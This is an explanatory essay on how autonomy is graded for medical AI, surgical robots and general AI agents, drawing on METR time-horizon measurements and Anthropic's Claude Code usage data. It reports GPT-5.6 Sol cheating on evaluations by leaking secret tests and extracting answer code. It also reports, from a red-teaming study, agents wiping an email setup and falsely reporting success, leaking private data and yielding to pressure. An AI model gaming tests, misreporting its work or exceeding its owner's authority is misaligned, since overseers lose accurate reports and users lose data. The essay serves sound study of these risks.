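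The American College of Physicians (2026), which represents internal medicine specialists, accepts that Utah is proceeding in stages. It argues that agreement between software and doctors is not enough to establish safety, and that evaluators should also check for missed problems, medication errors and unequal effects on different groups of patients. It opposes unsupervised renewals until there is independent evidence on these points.

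The best argument for the pilot is that patients are also harmed when they run out of medicine. Pavelle claims that failure to take medicines as prescribed causes 125,000 preventable deaths a year in the United States, and that about 30% of the problem comes from difficulty getting the prescription. A slightly imperfect renewal service could save lives if the alternative is no medicine. But the state says it doesn't yet have robust evidence of benefits, because it postponed most measurements of them to later phases.

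Liability is less clear than for the eye test. The state's waiver preserves patients' right to sue, and the company must carry malpractice insurance or insure itself. Every renewal goes out under the licence of a doctor who works with the company. In phase three, that doctor would be the official prescriber for patients whose cases he or she had never seen. In Stanford Law School's *Utah is experimenting with a new role for AI*, Michelle Mello, a professor of law and health policy, says courts have not settled these questions, mostly because nobody has asked them to yet.

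It is also unclear whether Doctronic needs the FDA's permission, since a state can waive only its own rules. The company's executives declined to tell the Associated Press whether they had asked for it. Doctronic began serving patients, under supervision, while the state was still gathering evidence, whereas LumineticsCore could not make a referral until it had passed a 900-person trial that compared its results with an independent standard.

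ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026) describes a pilot in Utah in which Nolla Health's system can write first prescriptions for mild acne, using photographs of the face. It chooses only from creams and other topical treatments that the state has approved in advance. Doctors approve every prescription for the first 100 patients. According to ABC News' *Utah medical company announces 'AI-powered prescriptions'* (2026), the company must then reach 95% agreement with doctors, have no serious adverse events and get the state's written approval before the system can prescribe directly.

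### Medical agents in 2026

These products each do one narrow job. Researchers are also building medical agents that combine several, such as reading a scan, comparing it with earlier ones and drafting the report. *The Path to Self-Evolving Clinical Systems* (Zhu, Tian and colleagues, 2026) reviews more than 300 studies, mostly on medical imaging, and sorts agents into three levels. At Level 1 an agent makes suggestions and a clinician confirms every decision. At Level 2 it plans the work and uses other software, but a clinician reviews the result before anyone acts on it. At Level 3 it runs the whole process, from checking the quality of an image to scheduling the follow-up, and calls a person only for exceptions.

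Zhu and colleagues conclude that no current system fully reaches Level 3. LumineticsCore can still have been "autonomous" since 2018, because the AMA's definition requires independence only in a single interpretation, while Level 3 requires it across an entire workflow. If Doctronic reaches its third phase, it will come close to Level 3 for one simple workflow.

### Surgical robots

Surgery has a scale of its own, which Guang-Zhong Yang and colleagues proposed in 2017 and modelled on the levels of driving automation.

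| Level | What the robot does | What the surgeon does |
|---|---|---|
| 0: No autonomy | Follows the surgeon's commands | Controls every movement |
| 1: Robot assistance | Guides or steadies the instrument | Keeps continuous control |
| 2: Task autonomy | Performs a set task, such as a row of stitches | Chooses and starts the task |
| 3: Conditional autonomy | Proposes plans and carries one out | Selects or approves the plan |
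| 4: High autonomy | Makes medical decisions and acts on them | Supervises |
| 5: Full autonomy | Performs the whole operation | Nothing |

Most robots in hospitals are at the bottom of this scale. The best known, the da Vinci, is essentially at Level 0, because its arms reproduce the hand movements of a surgeon at a console. In 2024 Audrey Lee and colleagues reviewed 49 surgical robots that the FDA had cleared between 2015 and 2023. They put 86% at Level 1, 6% at Level 3 and the rest at Level 2. Their version of the scale started at Level 1, so their Level 1 group includes robots that Yang's team would have put at Level 0.

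Laboratory robots can do more. In 2025 Ji Woong Kim, Axel Krieger and colleagues, most of them at Johns Hopkins University, described SRT-H, a system that controls a research version of the da Vinci. They tested it on part of a gallbladder removal, using organs from dead pigs. The task had 17 steps, in which the robot had to put clips on the duct and the artery that connect the gallbladder to the body and then cut both.

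SRT-H has two controllers, both neural networks trained on recordings of people doing the same job. The upper one uses the camera images to issue a short instruction in English, such as to grip the gallbladder or move the left arm a little to the right. The lower one turns the instruction and the images into arm movements. If the gripper misses, the upper controller can detect the miss in the next images and issue a correction. Because the instructions are in English, people can also read them to tell what action the robot is attempting.

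The robot completed all 17 steps on all eight test organs without human intervention, and it had not trained on any of them. Each procedure took a little over five minutes, longer than an expert surgeon needed. The robot corrected itself about six times per organ, so its success depended heavily on detecting its own mistakes.

SRT-H is hard to place on Yang's scale. Level 2 fits best because people chose the operation and laid out the steps, but the robot also worked through a long sequence and chose its own corrections without asking for approval. Levels 3 and 4 depend on who plans the treatment and makes the medical decisions, so a robot could become much better at cutting and clipping and still be at Level 2.

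The experiment was a long way from surgery on a patient. The organs did not bleed or move with breathing, and the robot did not have to free the gallbladder from the liver. A missed grip delayed the robot by a few seconds, but in a living person it might tear an artery. The robot succeeded in all eight attempts, but that result is statistically compatible with a failure rate of up to 31%. Human surgeons injure the main bile duct in roughly four of every 1,000 gallbladder removals, and a robot would need about 750 operations without such an injury to show that it does no worse.

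## AI agents and five levels defined by the user's role

The scales for cars and surgical robots refer to particular jobs, such as watching the road or stitching a wound. A general-purpose AI agent has no fixed job, since the same program may book a hotel and analyse a spreadsheet. Feng and colleagues therefore grade agents by the user's role, in five levels: operator, collaborator, consultant, approver and observer.

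### One request at five levels

"Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents" illustrates its levels with one example agent. The agent's model can operate a computer's windows and menus, and its tools let it browse the web, run code and write documents. The user shares the computer with the agent and wants to understand how generative AI has affected the American economy since ChatGPT came out in 2022. The model, tools and request are the same at every level.

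At Level 1, the user is an operator and does all the planning. The agent suggests search terms when the user opens a browser, summarises a report at the press of a key, and proposes lines of code for a chart. It may offer help unasked but doesn't act until the user accepts, so the user never has to take over.

The user becomes a collaborator at Level 2. The agent drafts a plan, and the user edits it and divides up the work, perhaps giving the agent the reading and keeping the data analysis. If the agent runs into a paywall, it tells the user, who decides whether to get the article or skip it. The user can take over the agent's share at any time, for example if it starts inventing references.

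At Level 3, the user is a consultant who mostly gives advice. The agent plans and does most of the work, but it asks the user which topics to explore further and whether its sources look reliable. The user can pause the agent and request changes, but may not be able to edit its work or take control directly.

At Level 4, the user only approves. The agent displays its plan without inviting comments, chooses the datasets and ignores articles it can't open. It has to ask the user when it is stuck, when it needs a password and before any consequential action, and the user can add other cases in advance. To settle the format of the report, a Level 3 agent might ask what the user needs from it, while a Level 4 agent proposes a bullet-pointed summary and asks for a yes or no.

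At Level 5, the user is an observer who can read a log of the agent's activity but can influence the agent only by pressing an emergency off switch. The agent never asks the user for anything. When it meets an obstacle, it keeps trying until it succeeds or changes its plan to avoid the obstacle. It then delivers a finished report with code and charts.

These levels combine how often the agent asks for help with how much power the user has to intervene, though the two can vary separately. Suppose an agent never asks for help, but its user can stop it at any moment, edit its files and restart it. The agent is at Level 5 based on how often it asks for help, but at Level 2 based on the user's power to intervene.

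### The levels of products on sale

The best evidence about real products is *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026). It documents 30 prominent agents as of 31 December 2025 and grades them on the five-level scale, which Feng helped devise.

| Type of product | Number | Usual levels | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat assistants with tools | 12 | 1 to 3 | ChatGPT Agent, 2 to 4 |
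| Browser agents | 5 | 4 to 5 | Perplexity Comet, 4 to 5 |
| Business agents during set-up | 13 | 1 to 2 | HubSpot Breeze, 1 to 3 |
| The same business agents in operation | 13 | 3 to 5 | HubSpot Breeze, 5 when it starts automatically |

ChatGPT Agent can use websites for its user but needs approval for sensitive steps such as paying. Comet, a web browser with a built-in agent, acts on its own after the user makes a request. HubSpot Breeze lets a business build agents that start when an event occurs, such as a change in a customer's record. The person who sets up a Breeze agent may spend an hour choosing its instructions and permissions, then play no part in its actions.

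Few of these products therefore fit a single level well. In the same chat window, an ordinary question may be at Level 1 and a long research task at Level 3 or above. Staufer and colleagues worry that users may not expect a request typed into that window to have consequences outside it.

They found a documented way to pause or stop 20 of the 30 agents. Four others, including HubSpot Breeze, act autonomously but have no documented way for users to stop them. The only control Feng and colleagues require at Level 5 is an off switch, so at least one product reaches that level without documenting one. According to the project's website, AI Agent Index (2025), only four of the 13 agents with the highest levels of autonomy disclose any safety evaluation of the agent itself.

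The researchers did not test how the agents behave, so they based the grades on public documents, demonstrations and companies' replies. The grades are good evidence of what developers designed or advertised, but a product may ask for help more or less often than its documentation suggests. The selection also excludes specialised agents and anything that can't reach Level 2, so it doesn't show how common each level is among all AI products.

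### Can developers choose the level freely?

Feng and colleagues treat an agent's autonomy as separate from its capability. HubSpot Breeze supports this view, since whoever sets up an agent can turn approvals on or off without changing the model. Two harder tests of the separation are whether a weak agent can safely have a lot of autonomy and whether developers can keep a strong agent at a low level of autonomy.

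A weak agent can be safe at Level 5 if its mistakes are harmless. Voyager, one of the paper's examples of a Level 5 system, plays the video game Minecraft, so its errors have no effect outside the game. An agent that writes economic reports is riskier because errors accumulate. If it got each step right 98% of the time and any error spoiled the report, only about 36% of its 50-step reports would be sound. A user who caught and corrected half the errors would raise that to about 61%. A bad report may do little harm if somebody checks it before using it, but the same error rate would be unacceptable in an agent that pays invoices.

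Feng and colleagues point out that involving users may introduce errors if the material is too complex for them to understand, and that a Level 5 agent could do better alone in that case.

More capable agents seem to move to higher levels, because approvals take time. Suppose an agent asks for permission 40 times a day and is wrong once in every 400 requests. Its user would see one bad request every ten days, and would probably have stopped reading requests carefully by then. The agent would still be classed as Level 4 but would operate close to Level 5. The paper raises this problem of "meaningless rubber stamping" but leaves it open.

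The products give weak evidence of an upward trend. The paper put OpenAI's Operator at Level 2 in June 2025, while ChatGPT Agent, which replaced it that summer, ranged from Level 2 to Level 4 by the end of the year. Competition could explain this just as well as capability could. Usage data from coding tools shows more directly how much freedom people give an agent once they trust it.

Limiting an agent to a middle level also takes some capability, so autonomy and capability aren't fully separate. A Level 4 agent has to recognise a consequential action before it can ask the user about it. If it can't, developers need to block the action with ordinary software or choose a lower level. I think the claim that the two are separate accurately describes what developers can do, but it understates how much an agent's abilities affect which choices are sensible.

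### Autonomy certificates and assisted evaluation

Feng and colleagues suggest that outside bodies issue "autonomy certificates", which would state the highest level at which an agent can operate with a particular model, set of tools and environment. The developer would submit a working agent and an "autonomy case", an argument with evidence that the agent behaves at a certain level and no higher. The outside body, which could be a government institute, a non-profit or a company, would run private tests and then either issue the certificate or ask for changes. A new tool or environment would require a renewal.

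Certificates would help evaluators decide what to focus on, such as a Level 5 agent's long-term planning or how a Level 3 agent decides when to consult the user. Certificates could also help developers combine agents, since a team of only Level 1 agents would wait for instructions and a team of only Level 5 agents might communicate too little for anyone to steer it.

One weakness is that a lower level may not mean a lower risk. The paper describes a hypothetical Level 5 agent that earns money by itself and a Level 4 agent that can do the same after one click from its user. It uses them to criticise companies' safety tests, which might count only the first agent as dangerous. The same example undermines certificates, since a buyer could find "Level 4" reassuring even though that agent needs only one click to do what the Level 5 agent does.

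It would also be hard to prove that an agent never exceeds its level. Even if it asked for permission correctly in each of 1,000 independent tests, its true failure rate could still be as high as about three in 1,000 (at 95% confidence). At that rate, an agent that performs thousands of actions a day would regularly exceed its certified level.

The paper proposes an "assisted evaluation" to find an agent's level. Evaluators set a pass mark and let the agent attempt some tasks alone. If it passes, it is at Level 5. If it fails, a helper gives it approvals in the next round, advice in the round after that, and so on until it passes. Evaluators can save money by starting at the level they expect.

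The result depends heavily on the pass mark. Suppose an agent completes 70% of the tasks alone, 85% with approvals and 95% with advice. It is at Level 5 if the pass mark is 60%, Level 4 if it is 80% and Level 3 if it is 90%.

A more serious problem is that this method again measures capability. Suppose a weak agent is designed never to ask for help and completes 40% of the tasks. By the paper's definition it is at Level 5, because it operates without the user. But with a pass mark of 60%, it would fail every round because it never uses the helper, and it would get no level.

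Counting how often people step in would fit the definition better. Lassiter and Bent list two ways to do this, the share of tasks in which a supervisor intervenes and the number of interventions per step. An agent that needed 30 interventions in 1,500 steps would score 0.02 on the second measure. Like α, though, this measure gives typing a password the same weight as rescuing a failed task.

### The same agent on three other scales

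Other researchers have built scales around the agent rather than the user. *Position* (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues, 2023) describes progress towards artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can do a wide range of tasks about as well as people. Its autonomy levels describe the AI as a tool, a consultant, a collaborator, an expert and an agent. These labels are easy to confuse with the user's roles, but here a "consultant" is an AI that helps when someone calls on it.

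Morris and colleagues link these levels to capability. But according to a summary by the Montreal AI Ethics Institute, better AI makes new ways of working possible without determining which one people should choose, so Morris and colleagues disagree with Feng and colleagues less than they seem to. Morris and colleagues also list a typical risk for each level. For example, people who use AI as a tool may lose their own skills, and AI that works as an expert could displace many workers.

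*Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, 2025) adapts the levels of driving automation. An agent with "intermediate" autonomy does most tasks independently but depends on a person for critical decisions. An agent with "high" autonomy does everything itself in certain circumstances, much like a driverless taxi within its operational design domain. The agent in the running example might complete a report alone if all the sources were free to read, but need supervision otherwise.

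They separately rate an agent's power to affect the world, which they call "efficacy", from 0 to 5. The rating depends on how much the agent can change and whether its environment is simulated, physical, or one it can affect only through people. An agent that can make small changes to physical objects gets a 3, as does one that can make substantial changes through people. This is a useful addition, but the categories don't fit agents that send emails or delete files, because these agents act without a human intermediary and don't handle physical objects. Their actions are still real and may be irreversible.

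Kasirzadeh and Gabriel consider full autonomy undesirable unless the agent's effects are contained, its abilities are limited and it reliably does what people intend. Mitchell and colleagues go further in *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed* (2025). On their scale, autonomy rises as users give less input and developers write less of the code.

*Artificial Intelligent Disobedience* (Mirsky, 2025) discusses machines that can refuse a bad instruction, as a guide dog refuses to lead its owner into traffic. At Level 2 of this scale, an agent handles well-defined parts of a job by itself, and at Level 3 it also decides when to hand control back to a person. Mirsky's example of Level 3 is a surgical robot that can stitch a wound alone but calls the surgeon if there is unexpected bleeding.

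An agent that stops because it can't open an article could still be at Mirsky's Level 2. To reach Level 3, it might have to notice that its data can't separate the effects of AI from those of other software, and ask an economist before continuing.

Asking for help therefore lowers an agent's autonomy on Feng and colleagues' scale, because it involves the user, but asking at the right moment raises it on Mirsky's, because the agent has to judge its own limits. The table gives approximate placements for the running example.

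| How the agent produces the report | Feng and colleagues | Morris and colleagues | Kasirzadeh and Gabriel | Mirsky |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helps on request | 1 | Consultant | Restricted or partial | 1 |
| Shares the work | 2 | Collaborator | Partial | 2 |
| Does most of it and seeks advice | 3 | Expert | Intermediate | 3, if it knows when to ask |
| Asks only for access and approval | 4 | Expert | Intermediate | 3, if it knows when to ask |
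| Works alone, with an off switch | 5 | Agent | High | 4 |

The last row shows that definitions of "full autonomy" also differ. Feng and colleagues say an agent can be fully autonomous even if the user can switch it off, but Kasirzadeh and Gabriel reserve the term for systems that operate without any oversight or control.

### Agents of Chaos

In *Agents of Chaos* (2026), Shapira, Wendler and colleagues studied what can happen when agents get broad permissions. They set up six agents with OpenClaw, an open-source program that connects a language model to messaging services, memory and other tools. Four ran on the Chinese model Kimi K2.5 and two on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. Each had its own virtual computer, an email account and access to a command line, where it could run almost any program. The agents could also rewrite their own instructions.

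Each agent had an owner, but other people could contact it by email or on the chat service Discord. For two weeks, 20 researchers talked to the agents and tried to make them fail.

In one case, a researcher who did not own the agent, called Ash, told it a fictional password and asked it to keep the password secret. She then asked Ash to delete the email containing the password. Ash had no tool for deleting emails, so it eventually suggested resetting the whole account. She agreed, and confirmed when Ash checked again. Ash wiped its own email set-up and reported success, but the message was still on the email provider's server. The owner had to reinstall the software.

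Ash asked for approval before a drastic action, as a Level 4 agent should, but it asked the wrong person. Feng and colleagues define the user as whoever makes the initial request, so the researcher counted as the user even though the account was for someone else. A scale based on the user's role needs a rule for whose approval counts when several people can give an agent instructions.

Other failures included the following:

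- **Private data.** An agent refused to reveal a Social Security number from an email, but then supplied the entire email with the number in it. Ash gave a stranger a list of 124 emails, most of which had nothing to do with him.
- **Endless tasks.** A researcher told two agents to keep answering each other. They did so for at least nine days and used about 60,000 tokens, the small pieces of text that language models process. That is not much text, but nothing in their instructions told them when to stop.
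- **Overload.** About ten emails with large attachments were enough to put an email server out of action, and the agents did not warn the owner.
- **Emotional pressure.** Ash had named a researcher in a public post without his consent. When he complained, it offered larger and larger concessions and eventually agreed to leave the chat server.

The agents also resisted some attacks. One refused to forge the sender of an email, another refused to alter stored messages, and one warned a second agent that a researcher was making the same suspicious requests to both.

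Shapira and colleagues, who include Mirsky, place the agents at Mirsky's Level 2. The agents could send emails, manage files and run commands by themselves, but they did not reliably recognise when a task was beyond them or when to defer to their owner. An agent that only gets stuck and waits does not qualify for Level 3. Yet the agents also took actions suited to Level 4, such as installing software and changing their own configuration, so they had permission to do much more than their judgment justified.

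They were not especially independent in other respects. They rarely used the functions that let them pursue a goal unprompted, and they often asked their owners for detailed instructions even after being told to act autonomously. Technical faults may partly explain this.

The study can't show how often such failures happen, because the researchers were looking for single examples and deliberately provoked them. The software was also at an early stage. But the examples show that a weak agent with email and a command line is unsafe at a high level of autonomy, even on an isolated computer. They also show a practical problem with autonomy certificates, which cover a fixed set of tools, because these agents could install new ones during a conversation.

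### Disagreement about the word "agent"

Neither Shapira and colleagues nor Staufer and colleagues try to settle what an agent is. Lassiter and Bent's September 2026 survey shows that current definitions differ widely. A 2026 textbook describes agents as software that perceives its environment, makes decisions and optimises networks. A research article from the same year requires them to complete specific tasks and communicate with other agents. The report-writing agent does not optimise networks and has no other agent to communicate with, so it might meet neither definition.

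The survey treats being an agent as a matter of degree along five dimensions: interaction with an environment, learning, autonomy, pursuit of goals, and consistency over time. This avoids a strict boundary but doesn't specify how to compare a system that learns well with one that works independently.

The confusion affects users as well as researchers. Lassiter and Bent cite a 2026 study in which people were unsure what an agent could do and when they needed to take over. Some hesitated to give it instructions at all because they didn't know how far it would go.

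Experts also disagree about whether fully autonomous agents exist. Lassiter and Bent report that none are yet in operation, while Staufer and colleagues rate several products already on sale at Level 5. Both can be right, because a business agent can qualify as Level 5 if it updates customer records without asking anyone, even though people chose its goal, its tools and the event that starts it.

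## What coding agents can finish and how long users let them run

Feng and colleagues' levels describe how much a developer intends an agent to do alone. Researchers have also tried to measure autonomy, mostly with coding agents. In early 2026, METR, a non-profit in Berkeley that evaluates AI models, estimated that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 would succeed about half the time at software tasks that take a human expert 12 hours. In February, Anthropic reported that its coding agent, Claude Code, typically works for about 45 seconds before it stops. People cite both figures as measures of autonomy, but METR's measures capability, while Anthropic's depends largely on what users ask for and permit.

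### How METR measures a time horizon

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines an agent's 50% time horizon as the task length, measured by how long a human expert takes, at which the agent should succeed half the time. METR introduced the measure in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa and colleagues, 2025) because it is hard to tell from benchmark scores alone what a model could do in practice.

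The suite that METR used until late 2026 has 228 tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. They range from looking up a fact to completing a job of about 30 hours, and a program can score all of them. METR hires professionals with about five years' experience, generally gives them the same instructions and tools as the agents, and asks them to finish as fast as they can. It then takes the geometric mean of the times from successful attempts. If one person needs one hour and another needs four, the task counts as two hours (the square root of 1 × 4) rather than the two and a half an ordinary average would give. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) points out that METR had no valid human times for 29% of the tasks and used an expert's figure instead.

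Each agent attempts each task six times, with nobody helping it. METR then fits a logistic curve, an S-shaped curve for probabilities, to the agent's results:

log(p / (1 − p)) = α − β log₂(t)

Here t is the time a human takes to do a task and p is the agent's chance of success, so p / (1 − p) is the odds of success. A higher α means a more capable agent, and a higher β means that success falls faster as tasks get longer. At the 50% horizon the odds are even and their logarithm is zero, so log₂(t) = α/β and the horizon is 2^(α/β).

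Suppose an agent has an α of 4.79 and a β of 0.693, with t in minutes. Then α/β is about 6.91, and 2 to that power is about 120, so the agent's time horizon is about two hours. Because 0.693 is approximately the natural logarithm of 2, each doubling of the task's length halves the agent's odds of success.

| Human time | Odds of success | Chance of success |
|---|---|---|
| 30 minutes | 4 to 1 | 80% |
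| 1 hour | 2 to 1 | 67% |
| 2 hours | 1 to 1 | 50% |
| 4 hours | 1 to 2 | 33% |
| 8 hours | 1 to 4 | 20% |

The agent's 80% horizon is therefore only 30 minutes. The formula gives a 99% horizon of just over one minute, but that figure is nearly meaningless. One of the original paper's main authors, writing for METR, estimates that measuring a 99% horizon would take about 300 highly diverse tasks of each length, almost none of them faulty.

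A 50% chance of success on two-hour tasks is an average over tasks that an agent completes reliably, tasks that it consistently fails, and tasks on which its results vary. METR, which first put GPT-5's horizon at 2 hours 17 minutes, reports that on tasks of between 90 minutes and three hours, the model always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Nguyen and Fithian found the same pattern across 26 models. When a model attempted a task several times, all the attempts had the same result in 83% of cases, compared with about 60% if the attempts had been independent. After a failure, another attempt is therefore less likely to succeed than the 50% figure suggests.

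METR says the time horizon does not measure how long an agent can act by itself. Agents are typically several times faster than people at the tasks they complete, so a task that takes a person two hours might take an agent 20 minutes. An agent can also run for a long time on easy work. METR would count a thousand one-hour maths problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times, because a thousand people could each solve one.

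The test involves autonomy in the sense that the agent works without help. Because METR gives every agent this freedom, the differences in their time horizons reflect capability rather than how much they are allowed to do.

### The trend since 2019

OpenAI's GPT-2, released in 2019, had a time horizon of a few seconds at most. From then until 2025, the horizon of the best models doubled about every 196 days. Estimates of the recent rate depend on which years and tasks one includes. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1*, which introduced the 228-task suite in January 2026, gives a doubling time of 131 days for models since 2023 and 89 days for models since 2024. A horizon that doubles every 89 days grows about 17-fold in a year, compared with 3.6-fold for one that doubles every 196 days.

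The table shows METR's estimates on that suite. The last row comes from Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*.

| Model | Released | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes | 1.6 to 6.9 minutes |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | February 2025 | 1 hour | 32 minutes to 1.8 hours |
| o3 | April 2025 | 2 hours | 1.2 to 3.4 hours |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3.6 hours | 2 to 8 hours |
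| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 5.3 hours | 2.8 to 12.2 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | About 12 hours | 5.3 to 66 hours |

Cotra, who works at METR, predicted in January that the longest horizon would reach 24 hours by the end of 2026. By early March she considered her software forecasts much too conservative. However, she doesn't take the 12-hour estimate literally, given the wide interval around it.

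The suite had too few hard tasks for such a strong model. Only 31 of the 228 take people eight hours or more. If an agent succeeds at most of these, its curve reaches 50% near or beyond the longest tasks, and the estimate depends more on the formula than on the agent's results. When METR added Claude Mythos Preview in May 2026, it warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. Analytical choices also affect long horizons more than short ones. When METR (2026) corrected a statistical mistake in March, recent models' horizons fell by up to 20%, while earlier models' horizons changed less.

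### Three estimates for GPT-5.6 Sol

In June 2026 METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and declined to give a firm figure, mainly because the model cheated. Its detected rate of cheating was the highest of any public model METR had tested with its standard set-up. In one task, the model hid code in its intermediate submissions that revealed information about the secret tests. In another, it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer.

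METR normally counts cheating as failure, which would give GPT-5.6 Sol a 50% horizon of about 11.3 hours, with a confidence interval from 5 to 40 hours. If cheating counts as success, the estimate exceeds 270 hours. Excluding the attempts that involved cheating gives 71 hours, with an interval from 13 to 11,400 hours, but it also removes all the data for several informative long tasks.

The first method probably underestimates the model, since an agent that takes a forbidden shortcut might have been able to do the job properly. The second credits the model with work it didn't do. METR considers none of the three figures robust. It concluded from other benchmark scores and the long-term trend that the model was not significantly beyond the state of the art in software and research.

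METR notes that the wording of prompts and instructions can affect how often a model cheats, so the rate in ordinary use could differ. But someone deciding whether to let this agent work on their code unsupervised should probably worry more about the cheating than about which of the three horizons is right.

### Objections to the time horizon

METR accepts many of the criticisms of its measure, so much of the disagreement is about how much they matter. One criticism is that METR timed people on only five of the 31 longest tasks and estimated how long people would take on the rest. In a reply for METR, the main author says the tasks differ in length by a factor of about 10,000, so even large errors in individual times have little effect on the growth rate. But he passes on a colleague's warning that if METR consistently over- or underestimates the long tasks, it could misjudge how much progress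 sped up in 2025.

A reanalysis mostly supports this reply. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) varied the assumptions about human times and found that the doubling time changed by no more than 10%. The horizons of individual models were much less stable. Accounting for failed human attempts raised them by 28% to 47%. If the people METR timed were, as a group, faster or slower than average by as much as individuals usually differ, the horizons would change by a factor of 2.3. ErnestScribbler could not test whether METR had given harder tasks to stronger people, which could also affect the doubling time.

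Nguyen and Fithian question whether equal steps on the chart represent equal progress. They replaced METR's straight-line relationship between difficulty and the logarithm of human time with a flexible curve, which predicted results on unseen tasks better. The curve is almost flat between two and 30 minutes, so a 30-minute task in the suite is hardly more difficult for AI than a two-minute one. Going from three minutes to 30 is therefore a much smaller advance than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. They don't dispute the exponential growth, but they see no reason why longer tasks should fit the same line.

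The tasks are also tidier than most work. Each is self-contained, with clear instructions and an automatic score, whereas an employee often has to find out what a colleague wants or why old code was written a certain way. METR agrees, and says its agents did worse on messier tasks and when people judged their work as a whole. Its two-hour tasks are ones a new hire or freelancer could do in two hours, and an experienced member of the team might do them faster. High scores on such tasks are weak evidence that AI may soon replace much of the workforce, a suggestion that Transformer's *Against the METR graph* finds in many posts sharing the chart.

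The effect of task tidiness is hard to measure. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares METR-style estimates with records of how OpenAI and Google use AI internally. It finds that, at 80% reliability, the estimated horizons are 33 times as long as the one from OpenAI's records and 41 times as long as the one from Google's. However, the estimates are extrapolations from a general index of AI capability, not METR's own measurements of those models. Real work can also include tasks that nobody could complete as described, which would make the internal horizons look shorter. The internal results look better at 50% reliability. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that OpenAI's agents finished, without help, 46% of research tasks of two to four hours.

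METR has started to address the problem. In November 2026, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues updated its evaluations in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026). The update added much longer tasks and more open-ended ones, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Some capabilities were still growing exponentially, but the models were weaker where success depends on judgement. When METR asked them to design new AI evaluations, for example, its staff found none of the designs useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Progress has continued on tasks that a program can check, and METR (2026) judged Claude Mythos 5.2 a substantial step above Claude Fable 5.1 on these.

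Finally, a time horizon applies only to one kind of task. METR found similar horizons for mathematics, but horizons 40 to 100 times shorter for tasks that require using a computer visually, through its screen. It estimates that Claude Sonnet 4.5 has a horizon of about two minutes for making coffee in the real world. Results can differ even within machine learning. *WeirdML Time Horizons* applies METR's method to a set of unusual machine-learning problems and gives Claude Opus 4.6 a horizon of about 38 hours, three times METR's estimate. Its doubling time of about five months is close to METR's recent figures. According to METR, horizons seem to grow at similar rates across many domains, even though their lengths differ.

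The growth rate therefore has much better support than any particular horizon, but forecasts depend on both. A 12-hour horizon would have to double 3.8 times to reach 167 hours, about a month of full-time work. That would take a little over two years if it doubled every seven months, or about 15 months if it doubled every four.

### How people use Claude Code

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) examines how people use agents outside tests. It analyses millions of interactions with Claude Code and with Anthropic's public API, which other companies use to build Claude into their products. Claude Code is Anthropic's own product, so the company could follow whole sessions. The API data covers thousands of customers, but there Anthropic could examine only individual tool calls, such as running a command or sending a message. For privacy reasons, Anthropic's staff did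 not read the conversations, and Claude did much of the classification.

Anthropic uses "autonomy" loosely to mean how far an agent operates independently of human direction and oversight. Feng and colleagues treat autonomy as a developer's design decision, but Anthropic says it results from the model's behaviour, the user's habits and the product's design together. Anthropic's data suggest that all three have some influence.

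The simplest measure of how long users let an agent run is the length of a turn, which begins when Claude starts working and ends when it finishes, asks a question or the user interrupts it. The median was around 45 seconds and hardly changed over several months. The 99.9th percentile, which only one turn in a thousand exceeds, rose from under 25 minutes in October 2025 to over 45 minutes in January 2026, then fell slightly to about 42. Anthropic suggests it fell because the number of users doubled between January and mid-February, or because people returned from their holidays to more narrowly defined work.

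Turn length is a crude measure of autonomy. A faster model finishes the same job in a shorter turn, and a turn may be long because the agent got stuck. Many short turns probably also reflect small requests, such as a question about one line of code, which take little time however much the user trusts the agent.

By default, Claude Code asks for approval before each action, but users can let it approve everything automatically. People with fewer than 50 sessions used automatic approval in roughly 20% of sessions, and people with about 750 sessions used it in over 40%. Experienced users also interrupted Claude more often, in around 9% of turns, compared with 5% for people with about ten sessions.

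These two trends are compatible. Someone who approves every step can refuse a bad one and has little need to interrupt, while someone who lets the agent run has to stop it when it goes wrong. As users gain experience, they tend to move from what engineers call being "in the loop" to being "on the loop". Anthropic takes the interruptions as a sign that experienced users are still watching the agent. This is plausible, but they may also attempt harder tasks, which need more correction. The comparison may also be biased, because people who disliked how Claude Code worked were less likely to reach 750 sessions.

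Claude also limits its own autonomy by stopping to ask the user questions. It did so more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest, and on complex tasks it asked more often than users interrupted. It most often stopped to offer a choice between approaches (35% of stops). Another 21% of stops were to gather diagnostic information or test results, and 13% were to clarify a vague request. Users most often interrupted to supply missing technical context or a correction (32% of interruptions), and next most often to complain that Claude was slow, hanging or doing too much (17%).

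Asking more often on harder tasks would count towards Mirsky's Level 3 only if Claude asked at the right moments. Anthropic acknowledges that Claude may stop at the wrong moments or ask unnecessary questions. A feature that makes Claude propose a plan before it starts work could also explain some of the stops.

### Risk and autonomy on the public API

Anthropic took a random sample of 998,481 tool calls from its API, nearly half of them in software engineering. Of these calls, 80% came from agents with at least one apparent safeguard, such as restricted permissions or a requirement for human approval. A person appeared to be involved in some way in 73%, and only 0.8% seemed to take an irreversible action, such as sending an email to a customer.

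These figures are reassuring on average, but 0.8% of the sample is still about 8,000 irreversible actions, and the percentages don't show whether those actions had safeguards. Humans were involved in 67% of calls for complex work, compared with 87% for the simplest tasks. The true rates may be lower, because Anthropic's manual checks found that Claude sometimes labeled calls as having human involvement when they had none. But a customer may have staff who review the results later, which Anthropic can't see.

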